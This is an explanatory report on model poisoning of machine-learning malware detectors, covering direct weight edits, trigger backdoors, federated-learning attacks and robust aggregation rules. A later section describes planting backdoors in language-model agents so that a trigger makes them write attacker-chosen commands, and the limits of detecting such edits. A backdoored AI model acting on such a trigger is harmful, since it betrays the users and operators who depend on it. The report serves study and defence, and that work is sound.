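# Model poisoning of malware detectors: how attackers change a detector's parameters so that it misses malware

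## How malware detectors learn and what model poisoning changes

A malware detector is a program that classifies a file, an app or a stream of network traffic as malicious or benign. Many detectors now use machine learning. Their developers collect many programs already known to be malicious or benign, and a training algorithm uses these examples to set the detector's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output for any later file. In model poisoning, an attacker changes these parameters so that the detector misses malware it would otherwise have caught.

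Antivirus products use machine learning alongside older techniques. Signatures match threats that vendors already know, while heuristics and machine learning aim to catch new malware and malware that has changed enough to escape the signatures, according to *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025). That paper presents a public collection of 3.2 million files for training and testing detectors. The first known case of poisoning dates from 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

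### From a file to a score

A detector first reduces a file to features, measured properties that a formula can handle. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) described an Android detector simple enough to follow by hand. Drebin reads an app without running it and lists the permissions the app requests, the phone hardware it uses, the sensitive system functions its code calls, the network addresses in its code, and several similar items. Every distinct item is one feature, with the value 1 if the app contains it and 0 if not. The roughly 129,000 apps in the study yielded about 545,000 features, and each app contains only a small fraction of them.

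Each feature s has a weight w(s), which the training algorithm has set. The score of an app x is the sum of the weights of the features it contains:

f(x) = sum of w(s) over all features s in x

The detector labels an app malicious if f(x) is greater than a threshold t, and benign otherwise. Features with positive weights raise f(x), and features with negative weights lower it. Drebin's training algorithm, a linear support vector machine, searches for the weights that separate the malicious examples from the benign ones by the widest margin.

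The published weights are easy to interpret. For FakeInstaller, a malware family (a group of malicious programs with common code or origin) that sends expensive text messages, the largest weights are for a function call that sends texts (1.12) and the permission to send them (0.84). For GoldDream, which collects data from the phone, the second-largest weight (0.93) is for the name of the one server that receives the data. Some weights therefore affect a very large number of apps, and others affect little more than one family.

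The threshold sets the balance between missed malware and false alarms. Arp and colleagues set Drebin's threshold so that 1% of benign apps raised a false alarm, and the detector then caught 94% of the malware. A lower threshold would catch more malware but also flag more benign apps. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, which leaves the developer much less room to lower the threshold.

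Current detectors use more complicated formulas but end in the same comparison. The EMBER2024 format represents a Windows program as 2,568 numbers, including the file's size, the frequency of each byte value, entries from its headers, details of its digital signature, and 88 kinds of error or warning that can arise when software parses it. Joyce and colleagues trained a detector on these numbers with LightGBM, a method that builds decision trees one after another so that each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. They used 500 rounds of training, with 64 end points ("leaves") per tree. The detector caught 94.48% of the malware in the test set at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its parameters are the tests at the branches and the values at the leaves, and a file's score is the sum of the values at the leaves it reaches. In a neural network, the parameters are weights in several layers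 of sums, with each layer feeding the next.

### Where the examples and labels come from

A detector's quality depends on the files it learned from and the labels on them. Large security companies collect malware through their software on customers' machines and exchange files under sharing agreements, as Joyce and colleagues describe. Some buy commercial feeds. Another major source is the online service VirusTotal. Originally, anyone could send it a suspicious file and get back a report from several antivirus scanners, and VirusTotal passed the new samples to the antivirus companies in return. The service now checks each submission with more than 70 scanners and blocklists, and VirusTotal's *How it works* states that the participating companies use the results to improve their own systems. Paying customers can also obtain the files.

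VirusTotal reports each scanner's verdict on a file but gives no overall verdict, so anyone who wants a single label has to derive it, usually by counting detections. The rules vary considerably. Arp and colleagues called an app malicious if at least two of ten chosen scanners flagged it. *MH-1M* (2025), a collection of 1.34 million Android apps, recommends a threshold of at least four detections. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues labeled a file malicious if at least five products with no known business relationship detected it, and benign if no product detected it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. They discarded files that met neither condition.

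Detections need to come from unrelated products because scanners' verdicts are not always independent. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) reviews earlier research in which several groups of scanners gave closely correlated verdicts, partly because vendors copy labels from each other. Five detections may therefore reflect one company's verdict, copied by four others. Verdicts also change over time. EMBER2024 contains 6,315 files that no scanner on VirusTotal flagged at first, but that enough scanners flagged a month or more later for the files to be labelled malicious. *Maat* (2020) compared fixed counting rules over four months of 2019 and found that their accuracy fluctuated, especially for recent malware. VirusTotal did not rescan its stored apps automatically, so a label could stay wrong until a user requested a new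 scan.

Vendors cannot avoid this by training once on a carefully checked collection, because malware changes. Specialists call the resulting loss of accuracy concept drift. The EMBER2024 detector performed well on files that first appeared one to twelve weeks after its training data ended, most of which belonged to families in that data, but it did worse on 75 families that were not. Drebin had the same weakness, and Arp and colleagues found that adding just ten samples of a missing family to the training set raised the average detection rate by more than 25 percent. Vendors therefore have a strong incentive to collect new files quickly and retrain on them, even when the files come from strangers and the labels may still change. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers exploited this continual updating in the known real-world poisoning incidents.

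### One changed weight

An invented detector illustrates what changing the parameters can do. It has four features and a threshold of 1.0. The weights are 0.8 for sending text messages, 1.4 for requesting root access (full control of the phone), 0.9 for contacting one particular server, and 0.5 for reading the phone's identifier. The developers test the detector on 10,000 apps, half of them benign. An attacker then lowers the weight for contacting the server from 0.9 to 0.4 and changes nothing else.

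| Apps in the test set | Number | Features present | Score before | Score after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, plain | 3,500 | none | 0 | 0 | benign, unchanged |
| Benign, read identifier | 1,200 | identifier | 0.5 | 0.5 | benign, unchanged |
| Benign messaging apps | 250 | texts | 0.8 | 0.8 | benign, unchanged |
| Benign messaging apps that read identifier | 50 | texts, identifier | 1.3 | 1.3 | malicious (false alarm), unchanged |
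| Text-fraud malware | 3,000 | texts, identifier | 1.3 | 1.3 | malicious, unchanged |
| Root-access malware | 1,990 | root, identifier | 1.9 | 1.9 | malicious, unchanged |
| Downloader malware | 10 | server, identifier | 1.4 | 0.9 | **malicious before, benign after** |

The detector now misses the whole downloader family and classifies every other app as before. Its accuracy has fallen from 99.5% to 99.4%, and its false-alarm rate is still 1%. Routine retraining could easily cause a change that small. If the test set contains no downloaders, the attack does not change the measured accuracy at all, because none of the remaining 9,990 apps has the feature whose weight the attacker changed.

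Real test sets are, if anything, less sensitive to missed families. The malware in EMBER2024 falls into 6,787 identified families. Of those, 3,124 have five files or fewer, while twelve large families make up about a third of all the malicious files. The test set has 606,000 files, so a family with ten files accounts for less than 0.002% of it. Missing all 2,709 files from the 75 new families would lower a detector's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Overall accuracy mostly measures performance on the common families and on benign software.

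Testing each family separately would expose the downloader change if the testers had samples of that family, but it wouldn't show whether the misses came from an attacker or from an ordinary weakness of the detector. When Arp and colleagues tested Drebin on the 20 largest families one by one, it reliably detected all of them except Gappusin, even though nobody had tampered with the detector. Gappusin mainly downloads other malware and has few suspicious features of its own.

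If the attacker had instead set the weight for the phone's identifier to zero, the downloaders would also have passed, but so would all 3,000 text-fraud apps, and accuracy would have dropped to 69.9%. Changing the server's weight works because it affects only one family, and that family shows few other warning signs. The detector would still catch a downloader that also sent text messages, because it would score 1.7. In a neural network, a single weight usually contributes to the scores of many files, so it is harder to find a change that affects only one family.

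### Two definitions of model poisoning

Authorities disagree on how much the term "model poisoning" covers. Vassilev and colleagues define model poisoning attacks as attempts to "directly modify the trained ML model to inject malicious functionality into it". They include the false updates that a participant can send during shared training, since those act on the parameters themselves. They treat data poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of the training data, as a separate category. *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2023) similarly classes inserting or relabelling training examples as data poisoning, and tampering with the model's logic as model poisoning.

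*ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, defines model poisoning by its outcome. The "Poison AI Model" entry in its July 2026 version covers any manipulation of a model's weights that changes the model's behaviour or performance. It lists direct changes to the weights, training on poisoned data and fine-tuning (additional training of a finished model) as methods. Training on poisoned data also has its own entry, "Training Data Poisoning", so the two entries overlap.

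NIST's division helps a defender choose protections, since protecting a model file and vetting training data are different jobs. It fits less well when an attacker edits a detector that is already running on a victim's computer, because NIST places poisoning in general at the training stage but describes model poisoning in terms of a trained model. MITRE's definition covers this case. It also suits the downloader example, where the weight of 0.4 has the same effect whether someone typed it in or a training algorithm arrived at it from corrupted examples. From here on, this report uses "model poisoning" in MITRE's wider sense and states how the attacker changed the parameters in each case, whether by a direct edit, a corrupted update in shared training, or corrupted training data.

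### What attackers want

An attacker may simply want the detector to fail, which Vassilev and colleagues call an availability attack. The attack can cause false alarms as well as missed malware. In an early example from 2008, researchers fed spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail to a spam filter, which then blocked so much genuine mail that it was close to useless. Standard performance figures usually reveal such attacks, as they would reveal the zero weight for the phone's identifier.

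Malware authors benefit more from a detector that works well and misses only their own malware. The downloader example is a targeted attack of this kind. Vassilev and colleagues describe targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against, and the arithmetic above partly explains why.

A backdoor is narrower still, because the detector misses only files that carry a trigger, a mark the attacker chooses. Suppose that the invented detector has a fifth feature, a string of characters that no ordinary app contains, with a weight of zero. An attacker changes that weight to −3. Any root-access app that includes the string now scores −1.1 instead of 1.9 and passes as benign, as would an app from either of the other malware families. The developers' test still gives 99.5%, since no app in their test set contains the string. Testing each family separately does not reveal the backdoor either,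 because the detector still catches every malicious app without the string. However, the attacker has to control the malware as well as the parameters, since each file must carry the trigger.

### What each route requires

A direct edit requires access to the detector's parameters, either in the file that stores them or in the memory of the machine that runs it. *Model Manipulation*, from the research organisation RAND, lists the usual ways to gain this access: compromised suppliers, insiders, stolen credentials or badly configured systems, and tampering while a model is being packaged for release. RAND rates the difficulty as moderate and the consequences as high. Drebin's parameters may be within an attacker's reach because Arp and colleagues trained the detector on their own computers and then sent a finished model of about 280 kilobytes to each phone, where changing a few bytes would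 alter its verdicts. Such an edit affects one device until the next update overwrites it, whereas an edit at the vendor before release would reach every customer.

An attacker can also change a detector's parameters through federated learning, a form of shared training. Each participant (client) trains on its own data and sends only parameter updates to a server, which combines them into one model using a formula called the aggregation rule. To interfere, an attacker must control a client, either by joining or by taking over a machine that has joined. The attacker can then send any numbers as an update, though the other clients' updates dilute them. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker usually needs to control a large proportion of the clients to make the shared model fail in general, and that most backdoors fade if the compromised clients stop taking part regularly.

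Corrupting the training data requires the least access. VirusTotal accepts files from any user, so an attacker can put files where vendors will find them without breaking into anything. In a clean-label attack, the attacker supplies the files but does not control their labels, which come from the scanners; Vassilev and colleagues give malware classification as a natural setting for this attack. An attacker who also wants false labels must either get into the vendor's records or cause the scanners to make mistakes. Getting enough files into the training set is also hard. One percent of the EMBER2024 training set would be about 26,000 files, and Joyce and colleagues removed near-duplicates and sampled at random from the rest. But a vendor that trains on poisoned files builds the attacker's change into the official model and delivers it to all its customers, with a valid signature if it signs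 its updates. Retraining will not remove the change as long as the files stay in the collection.

MITRE's grades reflect the difference in access. In ATLAS, MITRE grades "Training Data Poisoning" as "realized", meaning attackers have used it in real incidents, and "Poison AI Model" as "demonstrated", which is one step lower.

Evasion differs from poisoning because the attacker changes the malware instead of the detector's parameters. If the downloader's author removed the server's name from the code, the app would score 0.5 and pass an intact detector. Adding a trigger also changes the malware, but the trigger works only if someone has already altered the parameters, so a backdoor counts as poisoning.

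## Rewriting a few weights in a PDF malware detector

An attacker can rarely find the right change to a neural network by hand, though this was possible with the invented app detector. In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) used a training algorithm to find the change. One of their four test models was a detector for malicious PDF files with 107,400 weights. After they changed ten of those weights, the detector passed most malicious files that carried a trigger but still classified 95.5% of ordinary files correctly.

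In the scenario Costales and colleagues studied, the vendor trains the detector on clean data and delivers it intact. The attacker later changes the weights in the memory of the machine that runs the detector. Earlier backdoor attacks on neural networks usually changed many weights before delivery. The researchers expected defenders to notice a large number of changes to a running program, so they looked for the smallest edits that would work.

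### The detector and its trigger

The detector receives 135 features of each PDF file, such as the number of authors, the length of the title and the number of JavaScript objects (pieces of code inside the document). Three layers of 200 units process these numbers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. A final layer of two units produces one score for "malicious" and one for "benign". The first layer has 135 × 200 = 27,000 weights, the next two have 40,000 each and the last has 400, for a total of 107,400.

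Costales and colleagues trained this network on 17,205 files, 11,153 malicious and 6,052 benign. Their test set was half malicious and half benign. The network's clean accuracy, the share of files without a trigger that it classified correctly, was 96.54%.

Their trigger combines an author's name five characters long with a total of two images. They picked these two features at random from those that have little effect on the detector's verdict. If the detector had relied heavily on either feature, changing its response to that feature would have altered its verdicts on ordinary files.

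Any PDF can have a five-letter author name and two images, unlike the trigger string in the invented example, which no ordinary app contains. Other people's malware would therefore sometimes pass by accident. Costales and colleagues do not report how many files in their collection have both values. They also defined the trigger by the numbers the detector receives, and they report no test with working malicious PDFs built to have those values. Setting an author's name and adding images should not be difficult, though, so the missing test probably matters less than it would for features tied to the malicious code itself.

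### Masked retraining

Costales and colleagues call their method masked retraining. They first copied a fifth of the training files, added the trigger to each copy, and labelled all the copies benign, including the malicious ones. They kept the original files in the set with their correct labels. A network that does well on the combined set will classify files with the trigger as benign and treat all others as before.

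Next, to measure how much each weight w matters for that goal, the algorithm calculates a gradient g(w), which indicates how much the network's error on the examples would change if w changed slightly. Weights with large gradients, positive or negative, are promising ones to alter, so the attacker selects a small number of them, either individually or as a block of neighbours.

Ordinary training also uses gradients. It repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

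new w = old w − η × g(w)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Masked retraining adds one factor:

new w = old w − η × m(w) × g(w)

The mask m(w) is 1 for the selected weights and 0 for all the others, which therefore keep their exact values. The few selected weights must produce the whole change in behaviour without disrupting what the fixed weights already do.

The attacker does all of this on their own copy of the network. The method uses mislabelled examples, as data poisoning does, but it counts as a direct edit because the vendor never trains on them and only the new weight values reach the victim's machine.

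The selection step makes the attack more successful. Costales and colleagues changed 250 weights in each of four layers of a network that classifies small photographs. With randomly placed blocks of weights, 82.48% of marked images received the label they wanted. This rose to 90.84% for the blocks with the largest gradients and to 92.79% for individually selected weights. They saw the same trend in their other models.

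### What ten weights changed

The table gives the results for the PDF detector. The last column does not appear in the paper but follows from its figures.

| Weights changed | Clean accuracy | Marked files classified as benign | Marked malicious files that pass (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.54% | 54.07% | 8% |
| 10 neighbours in the first layer | 95.50% | 93.02% | 86% |
| 100 neighbours in the first layer | 95.57% | 95.52% | 91% |
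| 10 in every layer (40 in total) | 94.27% | 91.11% | 82% |
| 100 in every layer (400) | 95.73% | 97.26% | 94% |
| 1,000 in every layer (3,400, including the whole last layer) | 96.53% | 97.03% | 94% |
| 10,000 in every layer (30,400, including the whole last layer) | 96.42% | 95.17% | 90% |

Costales and colleagues added the trigger to every file in the test set, half of which were benign. The 93.02% figure is the share of all these files that the altered detector classified as benign, not the share of malware that it missed. Out of 100 marked files, 50 of them malicious, the detector would classify about 93 as benign. At most 50 of those could be harmless, so at least 43 of the 50 malicious files, or 86%, would pass. If the detector wrongly flagged some of the harmless files, the share of malware that passed was higher than 86%.

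The same reasoning applies to the intact detector, which classified 54.07% of marked files as benign. (Costales and colleagues once describe this as the share classified as malicious, but that does not fit the labels they gave the marked files.) The detector therefore missed at least 8.1% of the marked malware before its weights were edited. Without the trigger, it missed at most 6.9% of the malware, even if all its errors were missed malware. The trigger alone is thus a weak form of evasion, and the rest of the increase in missed malware came from editing the weights.

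The edit also raised the detector's error rate on ordinary files from 3.46% to 4.50%, so it made 30% more mistakes. Costales and colleagues do not say whether these were false alarms or missed malware. Users are likely to notice extra false alarms, but extra missed malware may go unnoticed for a long time. A vendor that ran its standard tests on the altered copy would probably notice the higher error rate. But vendors normally run those tests before release, and the customer who has the altered copy is unlikely to own a large set of labelled PDFs to test it with.

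Larger edits almost eliminated the loss of clean accuracy. With 1,000 weights changed in every layer, clean accuracy was 96.53%, almost the same as before. An attacker therefore has to choose between changing few weights and preserving the detector's normal behavior on other files.

Costales and colleagues called an edit "effective" if clean accuracy fell by no more than five points and the figure for marked files exceeded 90%. They called it "highly effective" if the fall was under one point and the figure exceeded 95%. The ten-weight edit in the first layer meets the lower standard, and the 100-weight edit narrowly meets the higher one, with a fall of 0.97 points. The researchers trained the edit with 1,000 weights in every layer twice on the full data, for two different experiments, and the results differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points. Differences this small in the table may be due to chance,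 including the margin that makes the 100-weight edit "highly effective".

An attacker will rarely have the vendor's whole training set, so Costales and colleagues repeated the larger edit, which changes 1,000 weights in every layer, using less data. With a tenth of the files, the edited detector had a clean accuracy of 95.54% and classified 94.69% of marked files as benign. With 1% of the files, about 172 PDFs, those figures were 95.03% and 89.37%. The 89.37% is just below the researchers' standard for an effective edit, but it still means that at least 78% of the marked malware passed. Keeping the training data secret would therefore give a vendor little protection, because 172 labelled PDFs are not hard to find. The paper does not report how well the ten-weight edit works with so few files.

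Changing ten weights will not be enough for every network. When Costales and colleagues changed ten neighbouring weights in every layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, only 24.25% of marked images received the label they wanted, and accuracy on unmarked images fell from 99.24% to 88.15%. The PDF detector was an easier target in one respect, because it has only two possible verdicts and gave the wanted one for about half of the marked files before the attack, compared with 9% for the digits. Costales and colleagues did not test detectors built from decision trees, such as the one Joyce and colleagues trained for EMBER2024.

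### What the attacker needs

The edit is small but requires extensive access. Costales and colleagues assume that the attacker can run programs on the victim's machine with administrator rights. They also assume that the attacker knows the network's layout and the value of every weight, because the gradients depend on all of them. They expect attackers to learn these details by reverse-engineering their own copy of the product. That is realistic for a detector that runs on customers' computers, but much less so for one that runs only on the vendor's servers.

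Intruders often spend months in a system before they act, and Costales and colleagues think the vendor will very likely have changed the weights in that time. An edit calculated for the old weights may not work on the new ones, so the attacker would have to repeat the retraining. An edit in memory also doesn't change the stored copy of the detector, so restarting the program should restore the original weights.

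### Why not switch the detector off?

An intruder with administrator rights could more simply stop the detector or add the malware to the list of files it ignores. Costales and colleagues do not discuss these options, but they consider a crude attack that sets the weights to zero or random values. They prefer the backdoor because it is harder to discover and understand.

Their main argument is that investigators who found the change would struggle to understand its purpose. Specialists can eventually work out what malicious code does, however well it is disguised, but researchers have no reliable way to infer a purpose from a neural network's weights. Investigators might know that ten numbers had changed but not which files the change was meant to let through, so they could not easily establish what had already passed. Costales and colleagues also consider the edit more dependable than injected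 code, since faulty code often crashes the program and alerts the victim, while a program with changed weights keeps running.

They add that a small edit is easier to deliver, because security software may react to a large transfer of data. This argument is weak for the PDF detector, because its weights take up only 0.43 megabytes and an attacker could replace them all without sending much data. The argument is stronger for their photograph classifier, which takes up 184 megabytes.

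Stealth is a convincing reason to edit the weights if an attacker wants to stay in a network for a long time. An administrator can easily see that a detector has stopped, and an entry in a list of ignored files reveals what the attacker wants to protect. A detector with edited weights still catches other malware, and its settings look normal. The edit would be most useful on a machine that checks files for many others, such as a mail server, because controlling that machine would then help the attacker reach the others. The attacker would gain much less by editing the detector on a single laptop they already control.

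The edit stays hidden only if nobody compares the weights in memory with the vendor's original, since that would reveal all ten changes. Costales and colleagues did not test whether an administrator or intrusion-detection software would notice the edit, so their evidence that it would go unnoticed is much weaker than their evidence that it changes the detector's verdicts. They ran only one experiment against a defence, on the digit network, where they adjusted the retraining so that a run-time filter for marked inputs no longer worked.

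### Other ways to edit weights

Research on direct editing has rarely involved malware. Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, note that the attacks they reviewed mainly target image recognition on standard image datasets. Garg, Goel and Kumar (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, let all the weights change but kept each change very small, so that the edit could pass for rounding errors from converting a model to a less precise number format. They tested image and text classifiers. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, adjusted the weights of image classifiers directly, without training, by strengthening connections that the network hardly used. At least 96% of marked images then received the label the researchers had chosen, and accuracy fell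 by about 3%. They argue that no defence can be complete, because an attacker who knows the defence can adjust the weights to get around it. Other researchers flip individual bits in a computer's memory by disturbing the hardware. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits, which ruins the model and would be obvious to its users. Later bit-flip attacks plant backdoors. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, report that the number of flips in these attacks has fallen from 84 to one, but find that the attacks work unreliably from one memory chip to the next. Their own experiments also used image classifiers.

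### Direct editing in 2026

The newest work concerns much larger models. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, November 2026) presents Lazarus, a method that plants backdoors in language models by editing fewer than ten neurons, the units that make up the network. Zeng and colleagues tested it on three models, none of them a malware detector. These models can be used in agents, programs in which a language model writes commands and other software carries them out. When the backdoor's trigger appears in the text the agent is working on, the altered model writes a command chosen by the attacker.

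Whereas Costales and colleagues looked for weights with a strong influence on the behaviour they wanted, Zeng and colleagues looked for neurons with almost no influence on the model's normal output, so that repurposing them would lose little. They calculated the new weights directly and could then refine them with a short round of training that left the rest of the model fixed, much as masked retraining does.

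In the smallest model, Microsoft researchers edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer, using 23 example sessions. The model then wrote the command in at least 98.8% of the test sessions that contained the trigger, and in none of the others. Each neuron has thousands of weights, so this edit changed far more weights than the ten in the PDF detector, but still only a tiny part of the model. The method was less consistent on the two larger models, where it worked 51% to 99.5% of the time depending on the set-up, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). It also lowered one of those models' pass rate on a test of ordinary agent tasks from 46.59% to 42.05%. The success rates measure how often a model wrote a harmless test command, and writing a command is only the first step of a real attack. Microsoft has not seen any attackers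 use the technique.

As with the PDF detector, the attacker must be able to change the stored weights. The Hacker News lists much the same routes to that access as RAND does, along with people who publish modified models on public download sites. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), posted on Microsoft's security blog two days after the company announced Lazarus, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (files that store a model's weights) can lead to attacks through coding agents. Attackers may also need less skill than before, because an AI coding agent, Claude Code, came up with the central idea of Lazarus on its own in February 2026.

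AI agents can also search for such edits. Zeng and colleagues used an agent that built a detection program, which flagged 91.4% of the edited models without seeing the originals but also flagged 9.7% of the unedited models. If one model in a thousand on a download site had a backdoor, the program would raise about 97 false alarms for each backdoored model. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, said that detecting edits reliably requires comparing the weights with the originals, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Someone who downloads a modified language model may not have the original, but an antivirus vendor can keep a copy of every detector it ships.

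## Malicious participants in a shared detector for household devices

In federated learning, participants routinely send parameters to the server, so a dishonest one can influence the detector without breaking in, as an attacker would have to do to edit the parameters directly. Rey, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices*, trained a shared detector to identify infected household devices and measured the damage that one, two or three malicious participants out of eight could do. When the server simply averaged the parameters it received, one malicious participant could make the detector useless.

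### Training without sharing the traffic

The detector looks for network traffic from Mirai and BASHLITE, two malware families that let an attacker control many internet-connected devices as a group, called a botnet. Rey and colleagues used N-BaIoT, a public dataset of traffic from nine commercial devices: two doorbells, a thermostat, a baby monitor, a webcam and four security cameras. The dataset contains about 556,000 benign samples and 6.5 million malicious ones. Each sample is a network packet with 115 features that describe the recent traffic around it, such as the average size of the packets that two addresses exchanged in the last ten seconds.

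Traffic from a baby monitor or a security camera can reveal a lot about a household, and its owner may not want a security company to collect it. Federated learning avoids the collection by repeating four steps:

1. The server sends the current parameters to the clients.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data, which changes the parameters slightly.
3. Each client sends its new parameters to the server and keeps its data.
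4. The server combines the clients' parameters into one model, which starts the next round.

The simplest way to combine them is to average each parameter separately:

w = (1/K) Σ w_k

Here K is the number of clients, w_k is the value that client k sends, and w is the new shared value.

Household devices have little computing power, so in this design the clients are the base stations or access points that carry the devices' traffic. Each of eight clients held data from one device. Rey and colleagues kept a ninth device out of training to test how well the detector handled unfamiliar equipment. They held out each of the nine devices in turn and ran every experiment five times, which makes 45 runs.

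Sharing improved the detector. When clients trained alone on data that was 95% benign, their detectors missed 2.21% of the malicious packets from the unfamiliar device. The federated detector missed 0.18%, about the same as a detector trained on all the data in one place. Rey and colleagues also built detectors that learn only from benign traffic and flag anything unusual. For these, sharing cut the false-alarm rate on the unfamiliar device from 40% to 8%.

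The privacy that makes the scheme attractive also protects a dishonest client. The server receives numbers and cannot check whether they came from correct data, mislabelled data or no training at all. Some systems also hide individual updates through secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined result. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) point out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that the server then cannot spot an abnormal update or trace it to its sender. But unprotected updates can expose clients' data. In *SecureDyn-FL*, Soomro, Ur Rehman and colleagues (2026) reconstructed clients' data from such updates and scored 0.78 on a similarity scale on which 1 means identical.

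### Three attacks on the average

Suppose one parameter has the value 0.8 and honest training hardly changes it. Seven honest clients send 0.8, and a malicious client sends −5.6. The average is (7 × 0.8 − 5.6) / 8 = 0, so a single client has set the parameter to zero.

The attacker arrived at −5.6 by multiplying the current value by −7. Rey and colleagues call this attack model cancelling. If f of the K clients are malicious, they all multiply the current parameters by a factor α that satisfies

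(K − f) + α × f = 0

With eight clients, α is −7 for one attacker, −3 for two and −5/3 for three. If the attackers do this to every parameter, the shared model's parameters end up close to zero, and a network whose weights are all zero classifies every packet the same way. The attackers need no data, because the server sends them the current parameters in every round, but they do need to know how many attackers there are.

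Each training step normally moves the model's parameters in the direction that reduces its errors. In the gradient factor attack, a malicious client multiplies its step by a negative factor, which reverses the step and makes it large enough to outweigh those of the honest clients. One attacker among eight clients uses a factor of −15, so the average step is (7 − 15) / 8 = −1. The shared model then moves as far as it would in honest training, but in the opposite direction.

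In label flipping, a client poisons its training data by changing the labels. Relabeling benign traffic as malicious causes false alarms, while relabeling malicious traffic as benign makes the detector miss the botnet. Rey and colleagues describe both attacks but tested a combination, in which the malicious clients reversed every label they held. These clients then trained normally, so the parameters they sent were of an ordinary size.

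In these tests, 95% of the traffic was benign, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 95% accurate. Rey and colleagues therefore reported the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious packets that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0%, and one that flags everything scores about 10%.

With plain averaging, one malicious client consistently made the detector give the same verdict on every input, whether it used model cancelling or the gradient factor attack. Label flipping did less damage because each model trained on flipped labels counted for only one eighth of the average.

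One client in eight is a smaller share than attackers usually need, but it was enough here because the server accepted parameter values of any size. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) note in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* that a single client can move the average to any value when there is no such limit. In a federation of 1,000 clients, a lone attacker would have to multiply the parameters by −999 to cancel them, and even a crude size limit would prevent that.

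### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Researchers have proposed other aggregation rules that limit the influence of extreme values. With the median, the server sorts the values it receives for each parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if the number of clients is even. In the example, the median of seven 0.8s and one −5.6 is 0.8, so the attack fails.

With the trimmed mean, the server discards the c largest and c smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. If c is 1, it drops −5.6 and one of the 0.8s, and the result is again 0.8.

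Krum selects one client's whole model instead of treating each parameter separately. As defined in *KeTS* (2025), the server adds up the squared distances from each client's model to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and f the number of malicious ones. The model with the smallest total becomes the new shared model. In the example, each client has five such neighbours. An honest client's total is 0 and the attacker's is 5 × 6.4² = 204.8, so Krum also gives 0.8. Rey and colleagues did not test Krum and named it as future work.

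All three rules depend on an honest majority, but the exact limits differ. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, give the conditions under which the mathematical guarantees hold. For eight clients they work out as follows:

| Rule | What becomes the new shared value | Most malicious clients allowed, out of eight | Must the server know their number? |
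|---|---|---|---|
| Median | the middle value of each parameter | 3 | no |
| Trimmed mean | the average after removing c values at each end | c, which can be at most 3 | yes, to choose c |
| Krum | the model closest to its neighbours | 2 | yes |

A server rarely knows how many of its clients are malicious. *PoCQ* (2026) lists this as a drawback of Krum and the trimmed mean, and adds that all three rules require one party to see every client's update, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

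The rules also work best when honest clients resemble each other. Suppose all eight clients are honest, but only one has seen a certain kind of botnet traffic. Its training raises a parameter from 0 to 0.8, while the other seven clients still send 0. The average is 0.1, so the shared model would learn a little from that client, but the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all give 0, which discards what the client learned.

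Data often differ from one household device to another. In N-BaIoT, the webcam and one of the doorbells have no Mirai traffic. Rey and colleagues acknowledge that most of the proofs behind the robust rules do not apply to their clients, because the clients' data come from different distributions. They tried the rules anyway because the rules are simple and the intuition behind them still seemed sound.

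### Results on household traffic

The median gave the best protection overall. With one malicious client, the average F1 score was 92% under model cancelling and 90% under label flipping, but the worst of the 45 runs scored 0% in both cases. With three clients flipping labels, the average dropped to about 14%.

The trimmed mean failed whenever there were more attackers than values trimmed from each end. If two clients cancel the model, each sends −3 × 0.8 = −2.4. With c set to 1, the server removes one of these values and one honest value. The remaining six average 0.27, so the parameter loses two thirds of its value in one round. Even when enough values were trimmed, one label flipper could still push the worst run to 0%. The trimmed mean's only advantage over the median was a slightly better score when every client was honest.

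Rey and colleagues also tried resampling, in which the server replaces each model with the average of two randomly chosen ones. This makes the models more alike before the trimmed mean discards any values. Resampling improved the detector when all clients were honest, but it mixed malicious parameters into several averages when some were not. Under attack, trimming two values after resampling was mostly no better than trimming one value without it.

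Plain averaging did better against label flipping than any of the robust rules. The robust rules were most useful against wildly abnormal parameters, which a server could also catch with a limit on size, and least useful against parameters that looked ordinary. This is likely because honest clients' parameters differed so much that the rules often discarded the most useful ones. The results also varied so widely with the choice of malicious client that the average score sometimes rose when Rey and colleagues added another attacker.

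They argue that their results extend to much larger federations with the same percentage of attackers. This is uncertain because their tests had only one client for each device. A larger federation would have many clients with similar cameras, so a robust rule would be less likely to discard all of them.

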